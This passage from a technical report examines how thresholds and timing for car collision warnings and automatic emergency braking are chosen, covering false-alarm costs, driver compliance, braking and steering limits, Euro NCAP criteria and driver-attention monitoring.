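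Li Auto's results seem to contradict the argument. For its first 10 million km, the system that Wang and colleagues trained recorded when it would have braked, without actually braking. Experts reviewed every case and counted more than 100 correct activations for each wrong one. If the mix of situations were the same as in the illustration, that ratio would mean that fewer than about one look-alike in a million triggered the system.

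A high share of right activations is therefore possible even when the base rate is low, but only if the false-alarm rate is extremely low. That is easier to achieve for emergency braking, which can wait until a crash is close, than for a warning, which has to leave the driver time to react. The experts may also have accepted an activation as right without being sure that a crash would have followed. The ratio doesn't show how many dangers the system missed.

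If a system warned only before crashes, most drivers would hear it once or twice in their lives, and nobody could predict how they would react. In *Shouldn't Cars React as Drivers Expect?*, Källhammer, Smith and colleagues calculated from American figures for 2004 that a driver could expect a crash with injuries once in 107 years and one with only property damage once in 46. They conclude that drivers have to accept some warnings in situations that would not have led to a crash.

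### Deriving the threshold from costs

How many wrong activations are worth accepting depends on what each outcome costs. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong activation, *B* the benefit of a right one, and *p* the probability that the situation is a real danger. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

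If the benefit of a correct activation is 50 times the harm of a wrong one, the system should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the benefit is only five times the harm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

The first ratio might suit a quiet warning, since an unneeded beep does little harm. The second might suit hard braking, which can throw passengers forward and cause a rear-end crash. As a danger develops, its probability passes 2% before it reaches 17%, so the warning comes before the braking. A correct warning is also less valuable than correct braking, because the driver may not respond, but the threshold depends only on the ratio.

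*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes a similar arrangement for cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. The system gives a standard warning above one probability and a critical warning above a higher one. The paper calls one half a natural threshold for deciding whether the driver is fit to drive, though it allows for a stricter one. By the cost rule, one half is right only if wrongly judging a driver fit is as bad as wrongly judging a driver unfit.

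The base rate affects the rule through *p*. With 10,000 look-alikes for every danger and *B* = 50*C*, the system should act only if the score is at least 200 times as likely in a real danger as in a look-alike (10,000 / 50). If dangers and look-alikes were equally common, it could act on much weaker evidence.

On the golf cart, the lenient threshold wrongly confirmed 56 more empty patches than the strict one and caught 28 more obstacles. It was the better choice if missing an obstacle is more than twice as bad as a wrong confirmation, which it surely is. But about half of the patches held an obstacle. If there were 100 empty patches for each obstacle, a miss would have to be about 200 times as bad as a wrong confirmation for the lenient threshold to remain the better choice.

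The cost rule applies to the extra activations that a looser threshold adds, not to all of its activations. Setting A is the threshold in the illustration, and setting B is the stricter one that catches 85% of dangers. With setting A, 9% of all activations are right, well above the 2% required for a warning when *B* = 50*C*. But compared with setting B, setting A adds 9 wrong activations and only 0.1 right ones, so about 1% of the extra activations are right, which is too few to justify them. Setting A is better only if the benefit of catching one danger outweighs the harm of 90 wrong activations.

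Many systems act at a fixed distance or time to collision without estimating a probability, but such a threshold still implies a level of risk. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation...* illustrates this with simulated stops in which the sensing, the road and the car's behaviour all varied.

The average stopping distance in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) was 79.2 metres, and a car that started braking at that distance still had a 47% chance of a collision. The car had to start braking at 111.1 metres to reduce the risk to 1%.

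### When drivers respond to the error rate

Drivers comply less when many warnings are wrong, so the threshold affects both the hit rate and how likely drivers are to act on a correct warning. The calculation so far leaves out the second effect by assuming that every correct warning helps. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that 60% of drivers heed the warnings with setting A and 90% with setting B.

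| Per 100,000 km | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Wrong activations | 10 | 1 |
| Drivers who heed the warning | 60% | 90% |
| Dangers caught and heeded | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Setting B misses three times as many dangers as setting A but prevents more harm, because drivers respond to it more often. A choice that only weighs missed dangers against wrong activations can therefore be wrong. If catching a danger is worth 200 wrong activations, setting A is better when drivers always respond, by 180 units to 169. With the compliance rates in the table, setting B is better, by about 150 to 104.

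The result reverses if compliance falls less under setting A. If 90% of drivers heed setting B's warnings, drivers act on more dangers under setting A once about 81% of drivers heed its warnings. The result also reverses if setting B, the stricter threshold, catches fewer than 63% of dangers, because its better compliance would no longer make up for the misses.

How steeply compliance falls as fewer alarms are correct is therefore crucial. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured this in a simulated chemical plant. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of the faults and went off for 40% of the good products. The researchers varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how common faults were, from about 5% to 82%. After practice, the 56 participants responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct,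 and to almost all when 70% or 90% were.

If drivers behaved like this, setting A would do much worse than in the table. But the participants could not check whether an alarm was right. They also gained or lost the same number of points for each right or wrong decision, so by the cost rule they should have ignored any alarm less than 50% likely to be right, and many did. A driver has far more to lose from ignoring a correct warning than from looking up at a false one. In a second experiment, participants could check the alarms against other data, as drivers usually can by looking at the road, and the participants ignored far fewer alarms.

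Setting A is therefore a better choice when drivers can easily see why the system warned them. In Lees and Lee's simulator study, unnecessary alarms didn't reduce compliance over half an hour.

The argument for setting B is also much weaker for automatic emergency braking. The car brakes whether or not the driver trusts it, so setting A would catch 0.95 dangers and setting B 0.85. A strict braking threshold is justified mainly because a wrong activation does more harm than a wrong warning. Drivers can still switch the system off, however. If 40% did so with setting A and 10% with setting B, the effective catches would again be 0.57 and 0.77.

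### When nobody knows the costs

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows *C* or *B*. A false warning may irritate the driver for a moment, or it may lead them to disable the system. The benefit of a correct activation depends on the speed of the crash and on whether the driver would have braked anyway.

Setting a threshold still involves weighing missed dangers against wrong activations, even when the weights are not stated. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving contest. The entry's first braking setting responded at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 harmless runs. The contest's scoring favoured cautious braking. It did not penalise a car for being hit from behind and gave no extra credit for progress beyond 80% of the reference distance, so a wrong activation carried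 almost no penalty. The entrants warn that causing crashes from behind would be a severe hazard on a real road.

A designer who doesn't know exactly how many wrong warnings one right warning is worth can try a range. If the number is between 20 and 100, the threshold lies between about a 5% and a 1% chance of real danger. If every threshold in that range gives similar results on the road, the exact number doesn't matter much.

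Another method is to set a limit on false alarms and then detect as many dangers as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, and *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies it to a system that listens for hazards hidden from view. The limit allowed a false alarm in 1% of the short time windows that the system judged. This produced 58 false alarms per hour of harmless driving, because an hour contains so many windows. The harmless recordings lasted only about six minutes, so the estimate is based on about six alarms. Even so, the result is a good reason to set the limit per hour or per kilometre, which is how drivers experience false alarms.

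A limit can also come from a comparison with human drivers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when no part of the car is faulty. In the example, AEB may not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. With the American crash figures for 2004 and 2005 that Källhammer and colleagues and Lees and Lee quote, the limit is roughly once in 3.5 million km. Setting A, with a wrong activation every 10,000 km, would activate wrongly about 350 times as often as the limit allows.

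This limit is cautious in that most unintended braking doesn't cause a collision, but lax in that AEB can't prevent every rear-end collision it is weighed against. It applies only to wrong activations, so a system that never braked would pass, and a designer would need a separate requirement for the hit rate.

The hit rate alone isn't enough to set the threshold either. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) examines cars that learn about hidden traffic by radio. Braking at a time to collision of 2 seconds avoided every crash tested, while braking at 1.5 seconds avoided about 99%, with a lower risk of false activations. Whether the earlier braking is worthwhile depends on how many more false activations it causes, which the study left for later work.

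### Danger is a matter of degree

Applying signal detection theory requires sorting situations into dangerous and harmless, and people disagree about where the line is. Källhammer and colleagues had twelve people drive for about three hours in normal traffic in Sweden and press a button whenever something seemed risky. Six pressed it fewer than four times. The others pressed it more than a dozen times, and one of them pressed it 34 times. The base rate of danger therefore depends heavily on whose judgment the designer uses.

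The same problem affects the data systems learn from. Wang and colleagues had about a million labelled moments from recorded driving, and found that labels near the point of braking were often ambiguous because the labellers tolerated different amounts of risk. They stopped using about 70,000 of the labels to guide training.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock propose rating the danger of each situation from 0 to 1. In their air traffic control example, the rules define a conflict as two aircraft less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, but a busy controller may treat 8 miles as urgent when many planes are climbing and descending. On the road, a pedestrian walking briskly towards the kerb might rate 0.6. A warning would then count as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm, and no warning as 0.6 of a miss and 0.4 of a correct rejection. The designer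 adds up these fractions and calculates the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′ much as before.

This is fairer to a system that warns in borderline cases, but someone still has to choose the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues admit that such choices can seem arbitrary. A system that can only warn or stay silent also can't get a perfect score, because every borderline case counts partly against it. A degree of danger is also different from a probability. If there is a 60% chance that the pedestrian will step out, we find out within a second or two whether they do, but people who watch the recording may still disagree about how dangerous the situation was.

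The theory is still useful when there is no sharp boundary between dangerous and safe situations. A designer can define danger in several reasonable ways and calculate the rates for each. If the same threshold does well under every definition, the disagreement has little practical effect. Otherwise, the designer has to decide whose judgement the system should follow.

### Counting false and unnecessary activations separately

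A beep for a pedestrian who stops at the kerb and a beep for nothing both count as false alarms. Lees and Lee found that the two affected drivers very differently, and they argue that descriptions of warnings based on signal detection theory therefore need to be expanded.

The cost rule can account for this by using separate penalties for unnecessary and false warnings. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit for an unnecessary warning and 5 for a false one. A system that gives ten unnecessary warnings then has a total penalty of 10 units, and one that gives three false warnings has a total of 15, although it is wrong less than a third as often. The ratio of 5 is invented, and the right one probably differs between warnings and braking.

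Designers can also set separate thresholds for deciding whether an obstacle exists and whether the car will hit it. Requiring stronger evidence that the obstacle exists mostly removes false activations, such as those caused by radar ghosts, while requiring stronger evidence about its path mostly removes unnecessary activations for real obstacles. If false activations do more harm than unnecessary ones, the first threshold should be stricter, although raising either one can delay the response to a real danger.

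### Signs of a badly set threshold

Some problems show up in test results or in data from cars on the road.

- A slightly stricter threshold would remove many wrong activations and lose almost no right ones. The present one is probably too lenient. If a slightly more lenient one would catch many more dangers at little cost, the present one is too strict.
- Drivers respond less and less to warnings about the same kind of situation. Wiczorek and Meyer blame the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces on a "fail-safe" approach, in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid misses.
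- The share of right activations falls sharply in one condition, as it did for the golf cart in the evening. A single threshold may not suit all conditions, or the sensor may need improving.
- The misses have something in common. In another of Pan and colleagues' simulations, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead, but these were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which both measures of danger stayed below their thresholds until contact. A more lenient threshold at low speed would make more sense than one at every speed.
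- The test includes too few harmless situations to judge. The same simulation had only 18, and the system braked in 4 of them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.
- The system has never activated wrongly. It may be very good, but it may also act so late that it prevents little, and only its record in real dangers can settle which.

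## Finding the last moment to warn, brake or steer

Taken literally, "act only when necessary" means a system should wait until the driver can no longer avoid the crash alone. A designer can calculate that moment from the car's speed and the grip of its tyres. The same calculation gives the latest time for a warning.

### The braking and steering limits

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. If it brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so it has to start braking no later than

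TTC = *v* / 2*a*.

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 m/s². At 72 km/h, or 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop and has to start braking 1.25 seconds before impact. At 100 km/h, it needs 48 metres and 1.74 seconds.

To swerve instead, the car has to move sideways by a distance *y* before it reaches the obstacle. With a sideways acceleration *a*<sub>lat</sub> it moves ½*a*<sub>lat</sub>*t*² in *t* seconds, so it has to start steering no later than

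TTC = √(2*y* / *a*<sub>lat</sub>).

A sideways move of 2 metres at 5 m/s² takes 0.89 seconds. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so a faster car takes the same time to swerve, though it travels further in that time.

The two limits coincide at about 51 km/h. Below that speed, a driver can still brake to a stop after it is too late to swerve, while above it, swerving remains possible for longer than braking. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving at a steady speed, *v* is the closing speed.

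The crossing speed depends heavily on the assumptions. *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002) puts it at around 50 km/h for an obstacle 2 metres wide. *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving* (Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues) assumes stronger braking and a full lane change of 3.6 metres, and gets 71.6 km/h. That figure leaves out the 0.1 seconds the paper allows for the steering to take effect, which would raise it to about 79 km/h. In the first example, a slippery road that halves both the braking and steering accelerations lowers the crossing speed from 51 to 36 km/h.

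Real brakes also need time to build up force. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues included this delay when they simulated a compact car in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*. At 60 km/h, the car had to start braking 1.09 seconds before impact, whereas the formula gives 0.83 seconds for the same maximum deceleration. A designer who uses the simple formula should therefore add about a quarter of a second.

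### What a system loses by waiting

Jansson and colleagues, who developed a prototype at Volvo, held that a system must not brake while the driver can still avoid a crash by braking or steering. They accepted that such a system would often only make a crash less severe. The table shows the drawback of this rule, assuming that the brakes reach 8 m/s² instantly.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Result if full braking starts once both have passed |
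|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 0.89 s | Stops just in time |
| 72 km/h | 1.25 s | 0.89 s | Hits at 38 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 0.89 s | Hits at 70 km/h |

Late braking is still worthwhile because an impact at 38 km/h is far less dangerous than one at 72 km/h. But to avoid the crash at 72 km/h, the system has to brake at least 0.36 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. At 100 km/h, it has to brake 0.84 seconds before. A driver who was about to swerve may consider that braking unnecessary, and no one can prove that she would have crashed without it.

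In tests against an inflatable car, the 2002 prototype reduced its speed by 10 to 17 km/h from starting speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, which is less than the formula allows. Its brakes reached only 5 to 7 m/s², and its sensors stopped detecting the obstacle at close range.

Cars now on sale do better. In March 2026, Cellina, Donà and colleagues drove two recent models at a stationary dummy car (*Will it stop?*, 2026). AEB stopped them in every standard run below 40 km/h and in a couple of runs between 60 and 80 km/h. To stop from even 60 km/h, a car has to start braking about 1.04 seconds before impact, so in those faster runs, at least, AEB braked while the driver could still have swerved.

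The UN regulation requires a full stop from 40 km/h but permits an impact at up to 35 km/h from 60 km/h, which leaves room for a design that is more cautious about intervening. If the brakes acted instantly, a system that waited until the steering limit would pass both tests, since it would hit at about 23 km/h in the second. Stronger braking at higher speeds earns a better rating from Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests new cars for buyers, but also requires evidence that false activations are rare.

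A system can reduce the conflict by checking whether the driver has room to steer away. Ackermann and colleagues designed one that can brake or steer. At the last moment to brake, it predicts whether the next lane will be free at the last moment to steer. If so, the system waits and then swerves; otherwise it brakes at once.

They simulated a car at 100 km/h catching up with one at 25 km/h. When another car approached from behind in the next lane at 150 km/h, the system braked immediately. When that car was doing 120 km/h, the system waited about 1.2 seconds longer and swerved. Checking whether there is room to swerve would also help a system that can only brake, because if a barrier or another car blocks the way round, braking at the last possible moment is necessary even by the strict standard.

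### When no comfortable way out remains

Under a less strict definition, an intervention is necessary once the driver can no longer avoid the crash comfortably. In *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023) describe systems that act at this point, rather than at a fixed TTC or just before the crash becomes unavoidable. They argue that a driver who can still brake or steer gently will find the intervention a nuisance.

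The calculation uses the same two formulas with gentler accelerations. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers are comfortable braking at up to 4 m/s² and swerving at up to 2 m/s², though drivers differ. At 72 km/h, the last comfortable moment to brake is at 2.5 seconds and to swerve at 1.41 seconds. After that, the driver can avoid a collision only with a violent manoeuvre, and the system still has 0.16 seconds before it must brake.

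With these values, a system can wait until the driver has no comfortable option left and still stop from any speed up to about 81 km/h, instead of 51 km/h. At 100 km/h the conflict remains, because the car must brake at 1.74 seconds and the driver could still swerve comfortably for another third of a second. The extra range also means that the system will brake unnecessarily for some drivers, because they do swerve late and hard.

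The accuracy of this calculation depends on the model of the car. The last moment to steer changes if the car is already turning. Kovaceva and colleagues found that three simpler vehicle models, including one that treats the whole car as a single point, gave the wrong moment under some conditions.

### Adding the driver's reaction time

A warning has to come earlier than braking because the driver needs time to respond. If she takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, a warning at 72 km/h has to come 2.75 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is still 55 metres away. At 100 km/h, it has to come 3.24 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is 90 metres away.

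Most drivers at that distance will still act on their own. Some evidence comes from *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which analysed 75 dangerous car-following events recorded in China. Its fitted curve implies that at 36 km/h, half of the drivers had started braking by a time to collision of about 2.2 seconds. The formula puts the latest useful warning at that speed at 2.1 seconds, so the warning would have come after about half of the drivers had reacted. The share would presumably be higher in ordinary driving, since these events were selected because they became dangerous.

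A fixed reaction time is a simplification. *A farewell to brake reaction times*, a 2016 analysis of rear-end conflicts, found that drivers react faster when the situation looks more urgent. It describes braking as a fairly quick response to the growing image of the vehicle ahead, rather than a slow response to what a researcher marks as the start of the hazard. A driver looking at her phone doesn't see that image grow, so 1.5 seconds may be too short for her and too long for a driver watching the road.

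The formula also fails when two cars follow each other closely at the same speed. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate a time margin, which is how long the driver could wait before braking if the car ahead suddenly braked hard. It equals

(*D* + *v*<sub>t</sub>²/2*a*<sub>t</sub> − *v*<sub>h</sub>²/2*a*<sub>h</sub>) / *v*<sub>h</sub>,

where *D* is the gap, and the subscripts t and h mark the car ahead and the driver's own car. For the two cars in the first section, 12 metres apart at 80 km/h, there is no TTC but the margin is only 0.54 seconds. No warning given after the front car brakes could allow 1.5 seconds for a reaction. The system would have to warn about the short gap itself, and many drivers keep such gaps every day. To limit false alarms, Liu and colleagues' method requires both a short margin and a short TTC before it reports the lowest level of danger.

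### Predictions get worse with time

Warning 1.5 seconds earlier, to give the driver time to react, also makes the system's prediction much less certain. If another road user can speed up, slow down or turn with an acceleration of up to *A*, their position after *t* seconds can differ from a constant-speed prediction by as much as ½*At*². For a cyclist who changes speed by 1 m/s², the error is 0.8 metres after 1.25 seconds and 3.8 metres after 2.75 seconds. A car is about 1.8 metres wide, so at the last moment to brake, the system can often tell whether the cyclist will be in front of the car. At the last moment to warn, the cyclist could still pass well ahead of the car or well behind it.

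Any error in the measured speed also adds an error in the predicted position, which grows in proportion to the time. Jansson and colleagues represented all of these errors as a cloud of possible positions that widens as the system predicts further ahead. Their software calculated how much of the cloud overlapped with the car, and braked only when a collision was certain whatever the driver did. This required predicting only 1.5 seconds ahead.

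They also drove the prototype in real traffic with its brakes disconnected. It made some wrong decisions, mostly at low speed, but these seemed to come from bad measurements or objects that the sensors had only just picked up. They found no clear case in which it misjudged an object it had been tracking for some time. This is encouraging for very late braking, but it is little evidence about warnings, which require predicting almost twice as far ahead.

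Pedestrians are especially hard to predict because they can stop quickly. Esquer and colleagues assume that a pedestrian needs about a metre to stop, so their simulated system may not act until the pedestrian is within a metre of the car's path. Someone running at 8 km/h covers that metre and half the car's width in about 0.9 seconds. The system could therefore avoid a runner heading for the middle of the car's front only if the car was travelling at 40 km/h or less. Intervening earlier would save more runners, but the car would also brake for people who were about to stop at the kerb.

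### From warning to full braking

Systems deal with this uncertainty by acting in stages, starting with the actions that do the least harm if they are mistaken. The designer has to make a different choice at each stage.

**Warning.** The designer chooses how early to warn and whether to use more than one warning level. The system in *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* gives an advance warning at a time to collision (TTC) of 3 to 5 seconds and a collision warning below 3 seconds. It gives no warning if the car is moving at less than 15 km/h or closing the gap at less than 1 m/s.

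The car can move its brake pads up to the discs so that the brakes respond sooner. The driver barely notices, so a system can do this on weak evidence. The car can also warn the driver with a brief pulse of braking, which the driver does feel. Maier, Hellbrück and Sacher, in *A Visuohaptic Collision Warning Approach for High-Priority Braking Scenarios*, tested a pulse together with a strip of light at the edge of the driver's view. The designer has to decide whether the stronger signal justifies a jolt that may be unnecessary.

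Partial braking gives the system more time to determine whether full braking is needed. If a car travelling at 72 km/h starts to brake at 4 m/s² when the TTC is 1.6 seconds, it can wait 0.76 seconds before it has to brake fully, compared with 0.35 seconds if it keeps its speed. If the threat disappears during that time, the car has slowed by up to 11 km/h unnecessarily. The designer must weigh the extra 0.4 seconds of observation against a loss of speed that the driver and the traffic behind will notice.

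The last choice is when to brake fully, and what driver input should make the system release the brakes. A driver who steers or presses a pedal may have the situation under control, or may only be holding the wheel. In the tests by Cellina and colleagues, the drivers steered as little as possible because steering might have registered as a sign of attention and suppressed the braking. Uneven speed also seemed to matter. Before the runs in which AEB failed to stop the car, the speed had varied by about 16% of its average, compared with 3% before successful runs. The changes in speed may have registered as a sign that the driver was already responding, but this comparison includes only five failures and seven successes.

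The stages can follow each other quickly. In the same tests, the sound came a median of about one second before the braking, less than the 1.5 seconds assumed above, so many drivers would still have been reacting when the car began to brake. The cars also reached decelerations of 2 m/s² and 5 m/s² at nearly the same TTC, so there was little partial braking.

Liu and colleagues object that such sudden braking disturbs the driver. They propose that the car take over gradually as the danger grows, and tested this in simulation. A gradual response gives the driver more time to understand what is happening, but it has to begin earlier, so the car responds to more threats that would have gone away by themselves.

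### Experiments on early and late warnings

Genya Abe and John Richardson ran a series of simulator experiments on how alarm timing affects drivers. The first, *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (2004), compared early, middle and late alarms. Drivers responded to an imminent collision sooner with early alarms than with the other two. They trusted late alarms least, and their trust fell when the alarm sounded after they had started to brake.

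*The influence of alarm timing on braking response and driver trust* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) describes a second experiment, at 30 mph (48 km/h), in which the car ahead slowed either sharply or gently. Drivers with early alarms braked sooner and more consistently than those with late ones when the car slowed sharply, but early alarms were unlikely to improve braking when it slowed gently. Drivers trusted the early alarms more in both cases.

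In a third experiment, Abe and Richardson (2005) used speeds of 40, 60 and 70 mph and following gaps of 1.7 and 2.2 seconds (*Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*). Drivers' trust depended more on how promptly the alarm sounded than on how much it improved their braking. They expected the alarm before they braked and considered it late if it came afterwards. A designer who relies on trust ratings alone would therefore tend to set warnings earlier than safety requires.

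Drivers can also come to rely on early alarms. Abe and Richardson (2006) examined system failures in *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false one, and they braked late when an expected alarm didn't come. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one, and a missing alarm made no difference to them because they still relied on their own judgement.

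The case for early warnings is much stronger for distracted drivers. In *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions*, Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) used a moving-base simulator to test drivers who were busy with another task. Early warnings reduced collisions by 80.7% compared with no warning, and also prevented more collisions than late warnings did. A system that monitors attention could warn distracted drivers early and others later, which the next section discusses.

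In the pedestrian experiment described earlier, Large and colleagues found that when the warning came 2 seconds before a possible collision, drivers first braked 12.7 metres from the pedestrian and stopped 6.2 metres away on average. With a 5-second warning, they braked at 32.8 metres and stopped 18 metres away. At the target speed of 40 km/h, this means that drivers waited about 0.9 seconds before braking after the late warning and 2 seconds after the early one. They used much of the additional time to watch the pedestrian.

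### Warnings at the driver's comfort boundary

If drivers dislike warnings that come after they have braked, and don't need warnings long before, a designer could time warnings for the moment when drivers would normally brake. Boda and colleagues (2018) modelled this moment, the comfort boundary, for drivers approaching a cyclist crossing the road. They measured when drivers began to brake in a simulator and on a test track. This depended most on when the cyclist first came into view.

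Researchers in the European project PROSPECT then tested two warnings based on the model. Participants drove a real car on a test track while seeing a virtual road, and cruise control held the speed at 50 km/h. The cyclist came into view 4 seconds before reaching the car's path. Twenty drivers got the warning at a TTC of 2.6 seconds, about when the model predicts a driver would brake. Another 11 got it at 1.7 seconds, when nearly all drivers would already have braked. The researchers told everyone to expect the cyclist and the warning, and to brake after the warning once the situation seemed critical.

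Drivers braked 1.32 seconds after the earlier warning and 0.65 seconds after the later one. The median driver rated the timing of the earlier warning "just right" and that of the later one "too late", a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful, disturbing or unnecessary they found the warning, or in whether they would buy the system. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that drivers accepted the later warning better.

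Subtracting the braking times from the warning times shows that the first group started to brake 1.28 seconds before the possible collision and the second 1.05 seconds before. Warning drivers 0.9 seconds earlier made them brake only about 0.2 seconds earlier. This small difference suggests that the situation didn't seem critical to them 2.6 seconds before the possible collision, although the instruction to wait for the warning may have changed what felt normal. Most drivers already had a foot on the brake, so the experiment can't show how a distracted driver would have managed with the later warning.

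One boundary may not suit every driver. In the simulator study *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, 45 drivers tried a system with fixed timing and one that adjusted to each driver's reaction time. Both made driving safer, but the less aggressive drivers, who kept longer gaps, did not prefer the adjusted version.

### The 1.7-second criterion

The current version (July 2026) of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* gives credit for a warning that comes at a TTC of 1.7 seconds or more. This fixed limit applies only when the car comes up behind a pedestrian or cyclist moving in the same direction.

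The steering formula helps to explain why 1.7 seconds can be enough here. A driver who needs to move 2 metres sideways has about 0.8 seconds to react, but one who has to brake to a stop from a closing speed of 72 km/h has only 0.45 seconds, and few drivers could react that fast. The limit therefore suits a driver who can steer round the cyclist better than one who has to brake, and the protocol's description of these scenarios mentions steering after the warning.

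For a stationary car or motorcycle ahead, Euro NCAP scores the warning by the speed at impact after a robot brakes in response. The robot presses the pedal 1.2 seconds after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at about 4 m/s² in normal conditions. If the car added no braking force, the warning at 72 km/h would have to come 3.7 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle ahead at constant speed. The earlier estimate was 2.75 seconds. Braking half as hard adds 1.25 seconds, and the robot's shorter reaction time subtracts 0.3 seconds.

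### Signs that a system acts too early or too late

Recordings of the driver's pedals and steering can reveal bad timing, but the signs for warnings differ from those for braking.

| Fault | What it does | Signs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Warning too early | Draws attention to threats that go away, and teaches drivers to wait for the alarm | Drivers ease off but wait before braking; many threats end without any action; drivers brake late when an alarm is missing |
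| Warning too late | Tells drivers what they already know, or leaves too little time | The brake pedal is already down when the alarm sounds; ratings of trust fall; distracted drivers crash almost as often as without a warning |
| Braking too early | Overrides a driver who had a comfortable way out | Drivers press the accelerator or continue a gentle swerve; the obstacle leaves the path soon after braking starts |
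| Braking too late | Softens crashes that the car could have prevented | The car brakes at full force but still hits at high speed; drivers swerve before the system acts |

A quick response to a warning may mean that the warning was well timed, or that it came so late that the driver had to react in alarm. The PROSPECT drivers responded fastest to the warning they called too late. To tell these cases apart, an analyst also has to know how hard the driver braked and how much room was left.

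At 72 km/h, a warning at 2.75 seconds is too early for a driver who has seen the obstacle and is about to change lanes, and barely early enough for one who is reading a message. The same record can contain both cases, and averaging them might make the timing look right when it suits neither driver.

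## Using the driver's attention to hold back unnecessary warnings

If a driver watching the road and a driver reading a message face the same gap and closing speed, a system that measures only the road has to treat them alike. *Adapting Collision Warnings to Estimates of Driver Distraction* points out that an attentive driver may find a warning a nuisance even when the system has correctly detected a slowing car.

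Under the cost rule, the two drivers need different treatment because they differ in how likely they are to crash without help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver watching the road fails to respond to a queue ahead once in 5,000 times, and a driver reading a phone once in 20. If one necessary warning justifies 50 unnecessary ones, the system should warn when the probability of a crash exceeds about 2%. It should therefore warn the driver reading a phone, whose probability is 5%, but not the driver watching the road, whose probability is 0.02%.

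Crash records support the assumption behind holding back warnings from attentive drivers. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 15)* (Smith, Witt and Bakowski, 2008) cites the 100-Car Study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States. In 11 of the study's 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, the driver was looking away from the road just before or as the danger arose.

### What the car measures

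*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) describes a camera that records the driver's face and pupils, and software that estimates gaze direction from them. Head direction is easier to measure. Smith and colleagues summarise SAVE-IT, a five-year US research programme that used a camera to track only the head and treated drivers as looking away once they had turned it more than 20 degrees to either side. This method misses a driver who lowers only her eyes to a phone, although the longest and widest glances usually involve head movement too.

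Steering and pedal movements give indirect evidence of attention. *Key Human Factors Development Principles for DMS Enhanced Collision Avoidance System Development*, by Ljung Aust, Tivesten and colleagues, describes the approach of researchers at Volvo Cars, who advise against trying to diagnose drunkenness or low blood sugar from inside a moving car. Most people drive in much the same way, so a system can instead look for clear departures from normal steering, speed and gaze, whatever the cause. Gaze can also correct a misleading signal from the controls, as when the camera shows that a driver who is moving the wheel has been looking at her lap.

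The software then has to use these measurements to classify the driver's state. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines the states for which cars can earn points in its ratings.

| State | Sign |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Repeated looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
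| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more |

Three seconds is too long to wait when a queue of traffic is close, so Euro NCAP requires the collision systems to become more sensitive within one second of the driver looking away. After a short glance, they must remain more sensitive until the driver has looked at the road continuously for at least a second.

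### One queue, three drivers

A car approaching a stationary queue at 72 km/h has to start braking hard 1.25 seconds before impact, and the warning has to come earlier by the driver's reaction time. SAVE-IT assumed a reaction time of 0.5 seconds for a driver facing the road and 3.5 seconds for one who had looked away for at least two seconds. Its ordinary setting used 2.5 seconds regardless of attention, and is a natural fallback when the camera cannot track the driver's attention.

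| Driver | Assumed reaction time | Warning before impact | Distance from the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.5 s | 1.75 s | 35 m |
| Reading a phone | 3.5 s | 4.75 s | 95 m |
| Unreadable, for example behind dark glasses | 2.5 s | 3.75 s | 75 m |

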